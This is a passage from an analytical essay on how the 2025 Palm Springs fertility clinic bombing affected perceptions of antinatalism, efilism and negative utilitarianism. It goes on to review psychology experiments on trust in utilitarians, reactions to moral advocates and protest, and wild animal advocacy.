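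Public Seminar's *Lonely Anti-Natalists and Radical Vegans* (2025) quotes the bomber describing himself and a close friend, who had died a month earlier, as vegan antinatalists and "negative utilitarians". Hostile reporters therefore did not invent the association, but one term in a list of labels reveals little about what he understood by it.

### Antinatalism, pro-mortalism and efilism

The South African philosopher David Benatar gave antinatalism its best-known defence in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). His central argument is that if a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, while the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. On this argument, even a very happy life, with 80 units of pleasure and one of pain, is not worth starting, because never starting it avoids the pain and deprives nobody of the pleasure.

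The comparison changes once somebody has been born, because a living person can be deprived of pleasures. Benatar, answering coverage of the bombing in The Philosophical Salon, wrote that he is not a pro-mortalist, partly because death is a serious harm. Someone who already exists cannot stop existing without harm. He also wrote that killing people violates their right to judge for themselves whether continued existence is worse than death. He thinks having children is wrong but that people should keep the legal right to do so.

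Some philosophers have questioned whether Benatar can limit his argument to birth. The title of a 2012 reply to his book by Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett, "Better No Longer to Be", points to the difficulty. If life is as bad as he says, someone might conclude that it is better to stop living than to go on. Benatar's answer depends partly on how great a harm death is, which people can dispute. His objection to killing others is more secure, because it also rests on their right to decide.

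Writers on extremism disagree about whether pro-mortalism allows killing. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes pro-mortalists as people who may allow or even promote suicide but oppose harming others, and treats efilism as the more dangerous view. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) says pro-mortalists go further than efilists because they want sentient beings to die sooner, "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's definition of pro-mortalism, quoted in *Anti-Baby Zealot Blows Up IVF Clinic, Accidentally Becoming the Attack’s Only Casualty* (Wilkins, 2025), also includes killing others without their consent. Bartkus himself used the two terms interchangeably, according to Pozzoli. He also wrote that an earlier death should preferably be peaceful, but then carried out the bombing.

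Efilism takes its name from "life" spelled backwards. Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who posts videos as "Inmendham", invented it, and Pozzoli dates its appearance to the late 2000s. It extends antinatalism's objection to procreation from humans to every sentient species. The efilism forum on Reddit described DNA and the suffering of conscious beings as "the greatest problem in the universe". Not all efilists favour violence, and the forum had rules against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects its moderators adopted them partly to avoid trouble with Reddit. But several prominent efilists had excused violence or called for it, often against pregnant women.

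Unlike all three, negative utilitarianism is a general standard for judging acts, and it doesn't specify how much suffering a particular birth or death will cause. It leads to efilism only if one also accepts several factual claims: that life can't be improved enough to make continuing it the better option, that extinction is achievable and permanent, and that trying to bring it about wouldn't make matters worse. Suffering-focused writers who reject attempts to destroy the world usually dispute these claims.

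| View | Creating new lives | Deaths of those already alive |
|---|---|---|
| Benatar's antinatalism | Wrong | A serious harm; killing also violates a person's right to decide |
| Pro-mortalism | Adherents usually think it wrong | Better sooner; writers disagree about whether the view allows killing |
| Efilism | Wrong in every sentient species | All sentient life should end; adherents disagree about violence |
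| Strong negative utilitarianism | Wrong if it raises total suffering | Good or bad only through the effect on total suffering |

Benatar accepts that negative utilitarianism can lead to antinatalism, but he says that he isn't a utilitarian and that his arguments don't presuppose any particular ethical theory. His view differs most from negative utilitarianism over people who are already alive, because he counts death as a harm to the person who dies.

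### Which reports blamed negative utilitarianism?

The first reports that mentioned negative utilitarianism did so in passing. The *Los Angeles Times*, quoted by the blogger Althouse (2025), defined the view correctly and listed it with "abolitionist veganism", the opposition to all animal use, in what it called a "hodgepodge of philosophies". The security-industry association ASIS repeated the list in *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack* (2025). Rise to Peace (2025) included negative utilitarianism in a longer list, which it dismissed as a "word-salad of ideology".

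Other writers traced Bartkus's beliefs to utilitarian ideas about suffering. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, said that pro-mortalism stems from negative utilitarianism, which he defined as limiting suffering "while maximizing pleasure". That definition is much closer to classical utilitarianism, so he implied that a familiar-sounding wish to reduce pain and increase pleasure tends to lead to killing. The American Spectator called efilism "simply a negative utilitarian philosophy" and presented it as an extension of a culture of euthanasia. An essay in Public Seminar put a utilitarian impulse to reduce suffering at the core of Bartkus's beliefs.

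The journalist Max Read went furthest in placing the bombing within an intellectual tradition. His article *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism* classed Benatar's antinatalism and its offshoots as species of negative utilitarianism. It also connected Bartkus with the "Zizians", a small group that grew out of the rationalist community, an online network interested in reasoning and the dangers of AI. Some members face accusations over several killings, and Read described the group's leader, Ziz LaSota, as a negative utilitarian. Yet in a passage that Public Seminar quotes, LaSota doubted that humans would build a "net positive cosmos", which sounds like someone who weighs good against bad. Read found no sign that Bartkus took part in LessWrong (the rationalists' main forum) or had any interest in effective altruism, and he thought it wrong to call these cases a movement.

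*The Killers Who Are Doing You a Favor* (2025), a column on the conservative site PJ Media, discussed the bombing and quoted the passage about a benevolent "world-exploder", an older case that critics of negative utilitarianism had devised to discredit the theory. The column commented that this was surely a dangerous idea, but one "we have not banned".

Many reports explained the attack without naming the theory. The Intercept, The Washington Times, Pozzoli and Baumgartner focused on antinatalism, efilism and pro-mortalism. Another public radio report, carried by Michigan Public (2025), discussed nihilism and its history among Russian revolutionaries. The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* blamed a wider despair among young Americans, which it traced partly to debt, isolation and climate change.

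Nihilism was a poor description of Bartkus's views, because he had definite moral beliefs. He called pro-mortalism the "polar opposite" of nihilism. Baumgartner explains that efilists claim a moral duty to end sentient life, whereas a nihilist denies that there are objective duties. The official category has nevertheless tended to remain in use. Baumgartner discusses the attack under "nihilistic violent extremism", a label that American law enforcement also uses for networks that glorify mass killers. The mistake helped advocates of suffering-focused ethics by drawing attention away from the moral theory the bomber had claimed to hold.

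On this evidence, news reports mostly used negative utilitarianism as one label among several, while commentators mostly used it to explain the bombing. Antinatalism received more of the blame, and Benatar complained that journalists had given it prominence over views with a much clearer connection to killing. Wilkins and Read both traced the bomber's ideas to negative utilitarianism, but neither quoted a philosopher who defends it or a suffering-focused organisation. The only philosopher Wilkins cited, Metz, is a critic of the theory. Readers of Wilkins and Read therefore did not hear from anyone who holds the theory and rejects violence.

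### Bans, denunciations and replies

Reddit closed its efilism forum within hours. Baxter (2025) reports in *Was ‘efilism’ the extreme ideology behind the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing?* that the forum had more than 12,000 members, compared with over 230,000 in the main antinatalist forum. Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that "violence has no place on Reddit", while The New Republic attributed the ban to the company's policies on self-harm. YouTube removed a channel that Bartkus allegedly ran.

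Reddit had closed one forum for a position more extreme than antinatalism, and The New Republic noted that other antinatalist discussions remained on the site. PJ Media's columnist nevertheless wrote that Reddit had banned antinatalism, and took this as a sign that society was coming to regard the view as dangerous.

By the next day a replacement forum, r/Efilism2, had appeared with a notice that its philosophy did not encourage violence against others. Within hours, Baxter reports, somebody posted there to promote another new forum, r/AbolishSuffering, whose description called for making all life extinct as thoroughly and quickly as possible. The ban removed an established meeting place, but the number of members who moved to the new forums is unknown. The ban may also have confirmed a grievance, since Bartkus had complained at length that platforms were censoring his views. The name r/AbolishSuffering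 is also a problem for charities like OPIS, because anyone searching for groups that want to abolish suffering could find extinctionists using an almost identical slogan.

The day after the bombing, Mosher posted a video denouncing it. He wrote in an email to the Long Beach Post, "All causes have bad advocates", and complained in a video that Bartkus had "put the entire subject in jeopardy". He also denied encouraging violence. The Post contrasted this with an older video in which he said that the "end game" would require "some unpleasant activity" and that he wasn't advocating killing as a "first option". Brian Levin, founder of the Center for the Study of Hate and Extremism in California, accused him of glorifying acts that he avoids himself.

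Mosher's denial was weak because his earlier words had left room for violence. Benatar, by contrast, had repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalism, and his book had defended reproductive freedom. Levin, too, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the antinatalist movement to which Bartkus linked "specifically condemns violence". Even so, Benatar thought that much of the coverage gave readers little idea of his position.

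Critics of different kinds used the attack to support their arguments. Hollis (2025), in *Antinatalism*, called the view a destructive ideology that "must be eradicated". Morgan (2025), in the *Human Life Review*, wrote that the ideology was "at the heart of American thinking about life and death" and extended far beyond a few outcasts. Kristan Hawkins, who leads the anti-abortion group Students for Life of America, blamed "pro-abortion thinking". Simone Collins, a prominent campaigner for higher birth rates, told Baxter that antinatalists regularly sent her death threats, and that there might be more antinatalist terrorism and a conflict between the two camps.

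A movement can provoke this kind of opposition without choosing to, and these reactions had little to do with the details of anybody's ethics. Hawkins was attacking a position on abortion that Bartkus hadn't discussed. Few people with suffering-focused views could have prevented this, but all of them would face audiences in which some people had heard such accusations.

### The legal case and later developments

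In early June 2025, FBI agents arrested Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, when he arrived in New York from Poland. Prosecutors charged him with providing material support to terrorists, alleging that he had supplied materials for the attack, stayed with Bartkus for two weeks earlier in the year, and shared Bartkus's extremist views. Park died in federal custody in Los Angeles later that month, and the county medical examiner found that he had taken his own life, according to *Alleged Accomplice of Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bomber Died by Suicide* (Roberts, 2025). No trial took place, so no court tested the allegations about what the two men believed or how far their beliefs led them to act.

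ASRM, the American professional society for reproductive medicine, cited the bombing when it opposed a bill to repeal the FACE Act, a federal law that protects access to reproductive health clinics. Bartkus failed to stop the clinic's work, which continued in temporary premises. In February 2026 the city's planning commission unanimously approved a new building on the original site (Reyes and Lawson, 2026, *Planning Commission approves permit to rebuild fertility clinic damaged in Palm Springs*). The plans include a seven-foot barrier and a guardhouse, so patients and staff will have to live with more security.

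### What can one attack show?

Bartkus wrote on his website that he had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships and impulsive behaviour. The New Republic reports that he had long had suicidal thoughts, and he said that his friend's death had put him "over the edge". Daren Banarse, a psychotherapist who commented to The Washington Times on the basis of press reports, thought that philosophy alone rarely drives such violence. He pointed to isolation, distress and an online world that had "validated and amplified" Bartkus's views. The great majority of people with borderline personality disorder never attack anyone, so the illness doesn't explain the bombing by itself either.

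Bartkus also copied other attackers, an influence separate from moral philosophy. He directed readers to transcripts of recordings that he attributed to the man who murdered 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Pozzoli notes that Bartkus's website followed the question-and-answer format used by the gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019, and that Bartkus tried to broadcast the bombing live. Pozzoli interprets this as an attempt to establish himself as a terrorist in the eyes of an imagined audience.

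But the ideas did influence what he attacked. He said he chose a fertility clinic because it symbolised bringing people into existence, a reason that seems to make little sense without antinatalist beliefs. The most plausible account is that distress and a wish to die came before the ideology or developed alongside it, and that he then found in it a target, a justification and an audience. Nobody can tell from his case whether he would have hurt other people without the ideology.

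A low rate of violence among efilists wouldn't show that efilism is harmless. If Bartkus and Park both belonged to the efilism forum, fewer than one in 6,000 of its more than 12,000 members would have been involved in the attack. But judging efilism's effect requires comparing equally distressed people who do and don't encounter it, and a single attack can't provide that comparison. Even if efilism is dangerous, that is little evidence that suffering-focused ethics in general is, since its better-known advocates reject violence.

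The evidence about reputation is stronger. Bartkus said he wanted attention for his views, and national newspapers covered them within two days. Levin doubted that efilism would ever become mainstream but worried that the publicity would make it easier for unstable young people to find.

Benatar replies that any view can inspire violence, since some Christians have killed abortion providers and some vegans have turned violent. That is a good reason not to judge an idea by its worst adherent, but it helps small movements less. Most people know many peaceful Christians and can see that a killer is unusual. For efilism, and to a lesser extent antinatalism, the bomber may be the only adherent a newspaper reader has heard of. Negative utilitarianism is in a similar position, because hardly anyone outside philosophy departments can name somebody who holds it.

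### Effects on academic and charitable work

Public Seminar's essay, published four months after the attack, argued that efilism and antinatalism keep a "paranoid style" even in their academic forms. Its example was the philosopher Matti Häyry, who had argued together with the podcaster Amanda Sukenick that powerful institutions have repeatedly suppressed antinatalist ideas. The essay mentions neither his statement that he would not press the Big Red Button nor his revision of negative utilitarianism. An article on lonely extremists doesn't have to review a philosopher's other work, but such omissions spread the association with violence to people who have tried to avoid it.

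Journals have continued to publish in this area. The journal page for *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, an earlier article on his argument, lists two articles on antinatalism and procreation from 2025, by Andrea Sauchelli and Fumitake Yoshizawa, and one from 2026 by C. J. Leak in *Utilitas*. This suggests that editors did not stop accepting work on the subject. But peer review can take a year or more, so the authors may have finished much of this work before the bombing, and nobody can count the papers that other people decided not to write.

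None of the longer reports on the attack describes a charity that works on suffering losing donors, staff or partners because of it. This is weak evidence that no such losses occurred, since the reporters were asking about the bomber and his motives. A better test would be to compare donations, job applications and event invitations before and after May 2025, provided that charities also asked people who turned them down why they did so.

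## Does moral advocacy put people off, according to experiments?

News coverage of the Palm Springs bombing doesn't show what readers then thought of people who hold suffering-focused ideas. Psychologists can measure such reactions by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of a person or a campaign. The experiments below tested reactions to people who would sacrifice one life to save several, to vegetarians and to disruptive protesters. None tested reactions to a speaker who gives priority to preventing suffering in general, so applying the results to suffering-focused advocacy requires a further inference.

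### Trust in people who would kill to save others

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked Americans recruited online about strangers who had judged the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge to his death in its path. One stranger approved of pushing him because it saves more lives, a judgement psychologists call utilitarian or consequentialist. The other disapproved because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences, a judgement they call deontological because it rests on duties and not only on results.

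In the first test, 195 participants rated a stranger who approved of the killing as less moral and less trustworthy than one who rejected it. The difference was about one standard deviation on each scale, which is large for psychology. The researchers then used a trust game. A participant receives some money and can send any part of it to a partner, the experimenter multiplies what arrives, and the partner decides how much to send back. Sending more indicates more trust. When 144 people played for real money, each with only one partner, they sent 59% of it to partners who had rejected the killing and 40% to partners who had approved. In a larger repeat, the difference in money sent was smaller, about a third of a standard deviation, but the difference in ratings remained large.

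Participants rated the approving stranger as more moral if he said the decision had been very difficult than if he said it had been very easy, but they did not send him significantly more money. Their trust depended on the dilemma. When the man fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, participants still preferred the partner who disapproved, but by less. When someone diverted the trolley onto a track where it killed one worker instead of five, most participants approved, and they trusted both partners about equally. Everett and colleagues concluded that people distrust those who would use a person as a mere means.

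FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, of *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* and records it as successful. In a more recent test from China, *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), 159 people played a trust game before and after reading a partner's opinion on the footbridge dilemma. Both groups initially invested just under 6 of their 10 tokens. Afterwards, people whose partner approved of pushing invested 3.73 on average, a drop of about 2.2, and people whose partner disapproved invested 6.89, a rise of about 1.1. The analysis adjusted for participants' age, gender and social status but not for their own opinion of the dilemma. A second experiment, with 346 people, found a larger penalty for approving of a push by hand than for approving of a switch that drops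 the man.

That omission matters because Bostyn and Roets, who confirmed the original finding, have since qualified it. For *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) had the journal accept their plan before they collected any data. In their dilemma, a doctor at a military hospital can divert leaking gas from a ward of patients into a room with a single soldier. They wrote 32 versions, varying, for example, whether the gas was lethal and how many patients it threatened. Each participant saw eight partners' answers and said what they would do themselves. The analysis covers 930 of the 1,400 participants. Most of the others were excluded for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but the main results were the same with everyone included.

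Participants' own views affected their trust in a partner far more than any detail of the case did. On a five-point scale, those who favoured diverting the gas trusted a partner who agreed with them 1.22 points more than one who disagreed, and the gap was 0.79 points among those who opposed it. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so utilitarian partners received higher trust ratings overall.

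By these figures, a utilitarian speaker in this dilemma would be at a disadvantage only if fewer than about four in ten listeners agreed. If p is the share of the audience that agrees, the utilitarian gains 1.22 × p and loses 0.79 × (1 − p) compared with a speaker who takes the opposite view, and the two cancel when p is about 0.39. The same calculation for the credits participants handed over gives about 0.36.

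Researchers still disagree about why people distrust those who approve of pushing in the footbridge dilemma. In most of the 2016 experiments, the minority who approved showed no preference for partners who shared their opinion, which suggests that the judgement itself causes the distrust. In Bostyn and colleagues' pilot study, people who approved did trust others who approved, which suggests that disagreement causes it. Either explanation gives suffering-focused advocates reason to worry. A listener who believes that an advocate would destroy the world sees someone who approves of killing and holds an opinion that hardly anybody shares. An advocate who asks for morphine for dying patients has neither problem, provided that listeners hear only about the morphine.

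The distrust may be undeserved. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) found that people who rejected the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy to others but were not. But undeserved distrust can still put listeners off.

Utilitarian ethics also asks people to care about everyone's well-being equally, and this can put others off too. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) reports four studies, with 2,086 participants in total, that separated reactions to this impartial concern from reactions to sacrificial killing. Participants preferred someone without such impartial concern as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. In *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people associated utilitarian judgements with competence and deontological ones with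 warmth. Suffering-focused advocates often extend impartial concern to animals and to beings who don't exist yet. If these results carry over, this may harm their personal relationships more than their dealings with officials.

### Killing to prevent suffering

One of the dilemmas Everett and colleagues used in 2016 is much closer to suffering-focused ethics, because the killing is meant to spare someone pain. A soldier's leg is caught in an enemy trap, his comrades cannot free him, and the enemy will torture him to death. He begs his commander not to let that happen. Among 145 participants, 75% thought the commander should kill him. Participants sent 64% of their money to a partner who accepted killing to reduce the victim's suffering and 51% to a partner who thought killing was always wrong, but they rated the partner who rejected killing as more moral.

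This could mean that people approve of reducing suffering, or only that they approve of doing what the soldier wants. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier asked to die in half the cases and asked not to in the other half. Some participants met a partner who accepted killing whenever it reduced "overall suffering". When the soldier wanted to die, participants trusted this partner about as much as one who spoke of respecting the soldier's wishes. Participants thought worse of a partner who would kill a soldier who wanted to live than of one who refused to kill a soldier who wanted to die, although both ignored the soldier's wishes. This difference appeared in ratings of morality and trustworthiness but not in how much money participants sent.

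R. N. Smart's imaginary ruler, who painlessly destroys humanity without asking anyone, is like the partner who would kill an unwilling soldier. People will therefore probably distrust anyone they think endorses the ruler's act, and saying "it would reduce suffering" probably won't help. By the same reasoning, a suffering-focused view that requires consent should put people off much less, which is a reason to favour revisions like Matti Häyry's, whatever their philosophical difficulties. But the soldier faces certain torture within hours, and most people do not see ordinary life that way, so their approval of mercy killing on a battlefield is not evidence that they would accept a general theory based on the same reason.

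### Reproach, and what it costs the speaker

Listeners can also dislike an advocate who has said nothing about killing. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) studied how meat eaters react to vegetarians. When asked for words they associated with vegetarians, 47% of participants gave negative ones. The more strongly participants expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative their words were. The correlation could run either way, since people who already dislike vegetarians may also suspect them of looking down on others. In a second study, the researchers therefore asked some participants to imagine how vegetarians judge meat eaters before rating vegetarians, and others to do it afterwards. Those who imagined the judgement first gave lower ratings, so expecting reproach was enough to make participants rate vegetarians lower, even though the vegetarians had not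 criticised anyone.

In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), people who had gone along with a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, but uninvolved observers did not. The hostility seems to come from people who could be reproached for their own behavior.

If so, suffering-focused causes should attract very different amounts of resentment. Campaigning for pain relief reproaches hardly anyone, opposing factory farming reproaches most people, and antinatalism reproaches every parent. Denying that happiness has any value may also offend people by belittling what they have worked for, but neither experiment tested that. Nor did they test whether dislike of the speaker carries over to the cause. For example, a meat eater who finds vegetarians irritating could still buy less meat.

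Suffering-focused authors have made the stronger claim that people can lose friends and jobs for stating such views. In its critique of Toby Ord's essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that one possible reason academics have neglected negative utilitarianism is that its views are disturbingly dark and expressing them could harm one's social life and career. It cites writings by Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding in support. Häyry makes a similar remark about peer pressure.

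This testimony is good evidence that some people have felt pressure, but weak evidence of how common it is, since people who met no hostility have little reason to write about it. People also seldom know why an employer turned them down. The claims about friends fit the 2018 finding on friends and spouses. No experiment has tested the claims about careers, although researchers could easily design one by sending employers matched applications that differ only in whether the candidate has published on suffering-focused ethics.

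Philosophers who defend unpopular views about death have met open hostility. Protesters have sometimes got Peter Singer's talks cancelled because of his views on euthanasia and disability, and he has described being physically attacked at least once. His opponents included disabled people who thought he was denying their right to live, a much more personal reason for anger than meat eaters have for disliking vegetarians.

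### Moral and practical arguments

If moral reproach provokes people, advocates might do better to argue from costs and benefits. Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues (2020) recommend something like this in *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*, but they measured changes in the people who wrote the arguments and did not test whether the arguments persuaded readers.

Researchers randomly assigned participants to defend their own opinion in moral or practical terms. In one study, 218 Australian students wrote about a policy limiting winter thermostats to 20 degrees. Those who argued morally did not become significantly more extreme than those who argued practically. The researchers then looked for an indirect effect and found a small one. Moral instructions led people to use more language about values, mainly loyalty, authority and purity, and people who used more of it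 became slightly more extreme. In the next study, with 115 Americans writing about migration, using more of this language was not linked to becoming more extreme.

The migration study did find that people who had argued in moral terms were more eager to persuade others, by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. This could help or harm a movement, depending on how these people go about it.

Combining the two studies, the researchers found a correlation of 0.12 between extremity and language about loyalty, authority and purity, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. For language about harm and fairness, which suffering-focused advocates mostly use, the correlation was 0.09, and the true value could easily be zero. The paper's title overstates these findings. The studies also had no group that wrote nothing, so they compare two ways of arguing and cannot show whether arguing itself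 makes people more extreme.

Abeywickrama and colleagues do cite research on audiences, with mixed results. Leidner, Kardos and Castano (2018) found that moral arguments reduced Americans' support for torture more effectively than cost-benefit arguments did. Clifford (2019) found that people who read messages framed in terms such as harm said they would be more upset if those close to them disagreed. The first result is encouraging because few political issues are closer to the central concern of suffering-focused ethics than torture. The second suggests that the same arguments may also make disagreement more bitter.

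### Extreme protest and radical factions

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments on how people react to protest. Participants read about movements, including animal rights campaigns, whose supporters either protested moderately or took more extreme action, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme protest lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. These effects were largely the same whatever participants already thought about the issue. People judged the extreme tactics immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

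The loss of support for the cause should worry suffering-focused groups most, because it means that one group's behaviour can damage an idea that others share. However, *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical faction. This came from two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change, in which the description of the moderate group did not change. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so people identified with it more.

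The two papers share two authors and do not contradict each other. People withdraw support from those who use extreme tactics, and may give some of it to a group that visibly does not. Outside the laboratory, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the British public before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support the moderate group Friends of the Earth more. A survey cannot rule out other explanations as well as an experiment can, but this one followed real protests that people had heard about.

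This gives suffering-focused charities little reassurance, because in the 2022 experiments the benefit came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda. An efilist who peacefully publishes essays in favour of ending all life has an extreme agenda but ordinary tactics, so these results give no reason to think he makes milder groups look reasonable. A bomber does use extreme tactics, but the contrast helps a moderate group only if people know the group exists and see it as distinct from the radical one. Coverage of the Palm Springs bombing gave most readers no moderate group to compare Bartkus with. Injuring people with a car bomb is also much more extreme than blocking a road, and it is hard to say how either effect changes at that extreme.

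### Why factual corrections are a different matter

In political psychology, the "backfire effect" usually means that a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct, which is narrower than an advocate losing support. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that when conservatives read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction, they became more convinced that it had. The finding became famous, and many people concluded that arguing with the other side is useless or even counterproductive.

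The backfire effect has not held up well in experiments. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any of them. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three survey experiments, even under conditions that should have favoured it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) later showed that apparent backfire is strongly associated with unreliable survey questions, which suggests that some of the earlier cases were noise. Backfire may still occur in some cases, but people generally move towards accurate information, if only a little.

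These experiments measured whether people believe a checkable claim. Distrust of utilitarians, dislike of vegetarians and withdrawal from a protest movement instead reflect attitudes to people and groups, and someone can accept every fact an advocate offers while thinking less of the advocate. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) found in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* that fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 American election campaign made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but did not measurably change what they thought of him.

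The failure to replicate factual backfire doesn't show that moral advocacy is safe, and the evidence on distrust and reproach isn't evidence that factual corrections backfire. Suffering-focused groups can conclude only a little from the research on corrections. If they publicly correct the claim that they want humanity to die out, the correction will probably not strengthen the rumour, and some readers will believe the correction, though they may still dislike the groups.

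### How ordinary people weigh suffering against happiness

These reactions depend partly on how strange the view sounds. In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 people across nine experiments how they judge whole populations. On average, participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness, as many suffering-focused writers do.

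One measure of this asymmetry is k, the number by which weak negative utilitarians multiply suffering. Suppose someone thinks a world of 100 people is neutral when 60 are happy and 40 are unhappy, each equally far from a neutral life. Then 60 − 40k equals zero, so k is 1.5. Someone who needs 75 happy people has a k of 3. A strong negative utilitarian would never reach a neutral point while anyone was unhappy, so no finite k describes that view. These numbers are illustrations, and the conversion fails if the person imagines the unhappy lives as further from neutral than the happy ones.

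Other results in the same paper count against the strong form. Participants thought it good, not just neutral, to create new happy people. They also thought it better to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, which is hard to reconcile with any concern for total suffering. On reflection, though, they gave more weight to the total.

Ord's classification of negative utilitarianism includes two forms between the strong and the weak. In the lexical form, no amount of happiness can outweigh even the smallest suffering. In the lexical threshold form, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering that is bad enough. Most people's answers fit the weak form and conflict with the strong one. They are less informative about the threshold form, because someone who would accept ordinary unhappiness in exchange for ordinary happiness might still refuse to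 accept prolonged torture in exchange for anything.

The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites Caviola and colleagues as a sign that some asymmetry is more popular than symmetry among the general public. That is fair if it claims no more than "some asymmetry". The view that severe suffering should come first is close to what most listeners already believe, unlike the view that happiness is worth nothing. The experiments on trust suggest that this difference matters, because listeners tend to trust people who share their judgements, though nobody has tested this with judgements about suffering and happiness.

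### Which effects are solid?

The table gives a judgement of how strong the evidence is for each effect, and lists what else must be true for the effect to apply to suffering-focused advocates.

| Effect | Strength of the evidence | What the step to suffering-focused advocacy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| People distrust someone who would push a man to his death to save five | Strong, with repeats in the United States and China | Listeners think that the advocate approves of killing |
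| People trust those who share their moral judgement | Strong for one dilemma, with support from a pilot study | Judgements about suffering work in the same way |
| People dislike those they expect to reproach them | Moderate, from a few small sets of experiments | The advocate's cause implicates the listener |
| Extreme protest lowers support for a movement | Strong, in six experiments | The public connects the extremists with the advocates |
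| Radical tactics help a moderate group | Moderate, from two experiments and a survey | The public has heard of the moderate group |
| Arguing morally makes advocates more extreme | Weak and inconsistent | The effect exists |
| Corrections strengthen false beliefs | Mostly overturned | Not applicable to attitudes towards advocates |
| Ordinary people give suffering somewhat more weight | Strong, in a series of experiments | The advocate holds a mild form of the view |
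| Stating the view costs friends and jobs | Testimony | Those who report it are typical |

Even the strong results have limits. The trust games involved strangers on the internet and small sums, often less than a dollar, and participants decided within minutes of reading a sentence or two about their partner. Outside these experiments, advocates usually have more time to explain themselves, and their listeners may forget what they heard before it affects any decision.

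A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could show each participant one of several versions of a short talk on preventing extreme suffering. For example, one version could say nothing about happiness, another could deny that happiness has value, and a third could do the same but explicitly reject killing. Researchers could then measure trust in the speaker and donations to a pain-relief charity, and ask again a month later. Comparing the last two versions would show how much of the stigma an advocate can remove by rejecting violence, and the follow-up would show whether any of the effects last.

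## Can advocacy that persuades people still increase suffering?

Listeners can agree with a speaker, act sincerely on what they have learned, and still leave more suffering in the world than if they had never heard the message. The experiments on trust and reproach measured whether listeners turn against a speaker, which is a different risk.

### Animal advocates and wilderness

Baumann gave the example of animal rights supporters who also want to preserve wilderness. Wild animals suffer from starvation, disease and attacks by other animals, and more habitat usually means more wild animals. If a campaign convinces someone that animals matter, and that person then works to protect habitat, they may therefore add more suffering than they prevent.

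A person persuaded by suffering-focused advocacy may adopt only part of the advocate's view. They may care more about animals' freedom, or about species, than about what individual animals feel. Or they may care about what animals feel but think that life in the wild is mostly pleasant. Sleegers, Moss and colleagues, in *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes*, developed a questionnaire that separately measures how much people care about wild animals' welfare, whether they support intervening in nature, how idyllic they think nature is, and whether they think intervention is ineffective. A campaign that makes people care more about wild animals' welfare may leave the other three attitudes unchanged.

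In a small experiment reported in *Effects of farmed animal advocacy messaging on attitudes*, participants read a flyer about the suffering of farmed animals, a flyer about the environmental damage caused by animal farming, or a control flyer asking for help for homeless shelters. They then answered 21 questions about policies that affect wild animals. According to Faunalytics' *Farmed Animal Advocacy And Wild Animal Suffering*, those who had read about cruelty had significantly stronger "preferences for more habitat" than those who had read about the environment. This was contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, and they suggested that the cruelty flyer had, compared with the environmental one, strengthened preferences that would increase wild animal suffering.

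The result is weak evidence because the sample was small, and a gap between two flyers could mean that one raised support for habitat or that the other lowered it. The answers are also hard to interpret. Animal Charity Evaluators, in *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?*, points out that destroying habitat may itself cause suffering in the short term, so a participant who objects to bulldozing a forest because of the animals in it is applying the flyer's message sensibly.

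It is also uncertain how bad life in the wild is. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* criticizes work on duties to wild animals for often resting on speculative assumptions. This uncertainty matters to advocates who give happiness some weight, because for them preserving wilderness may not be a mistake. Strong negative utilitarians can ignore it, because on their view more animals means more suffering to prevent, whatever pleasures the animals also have.

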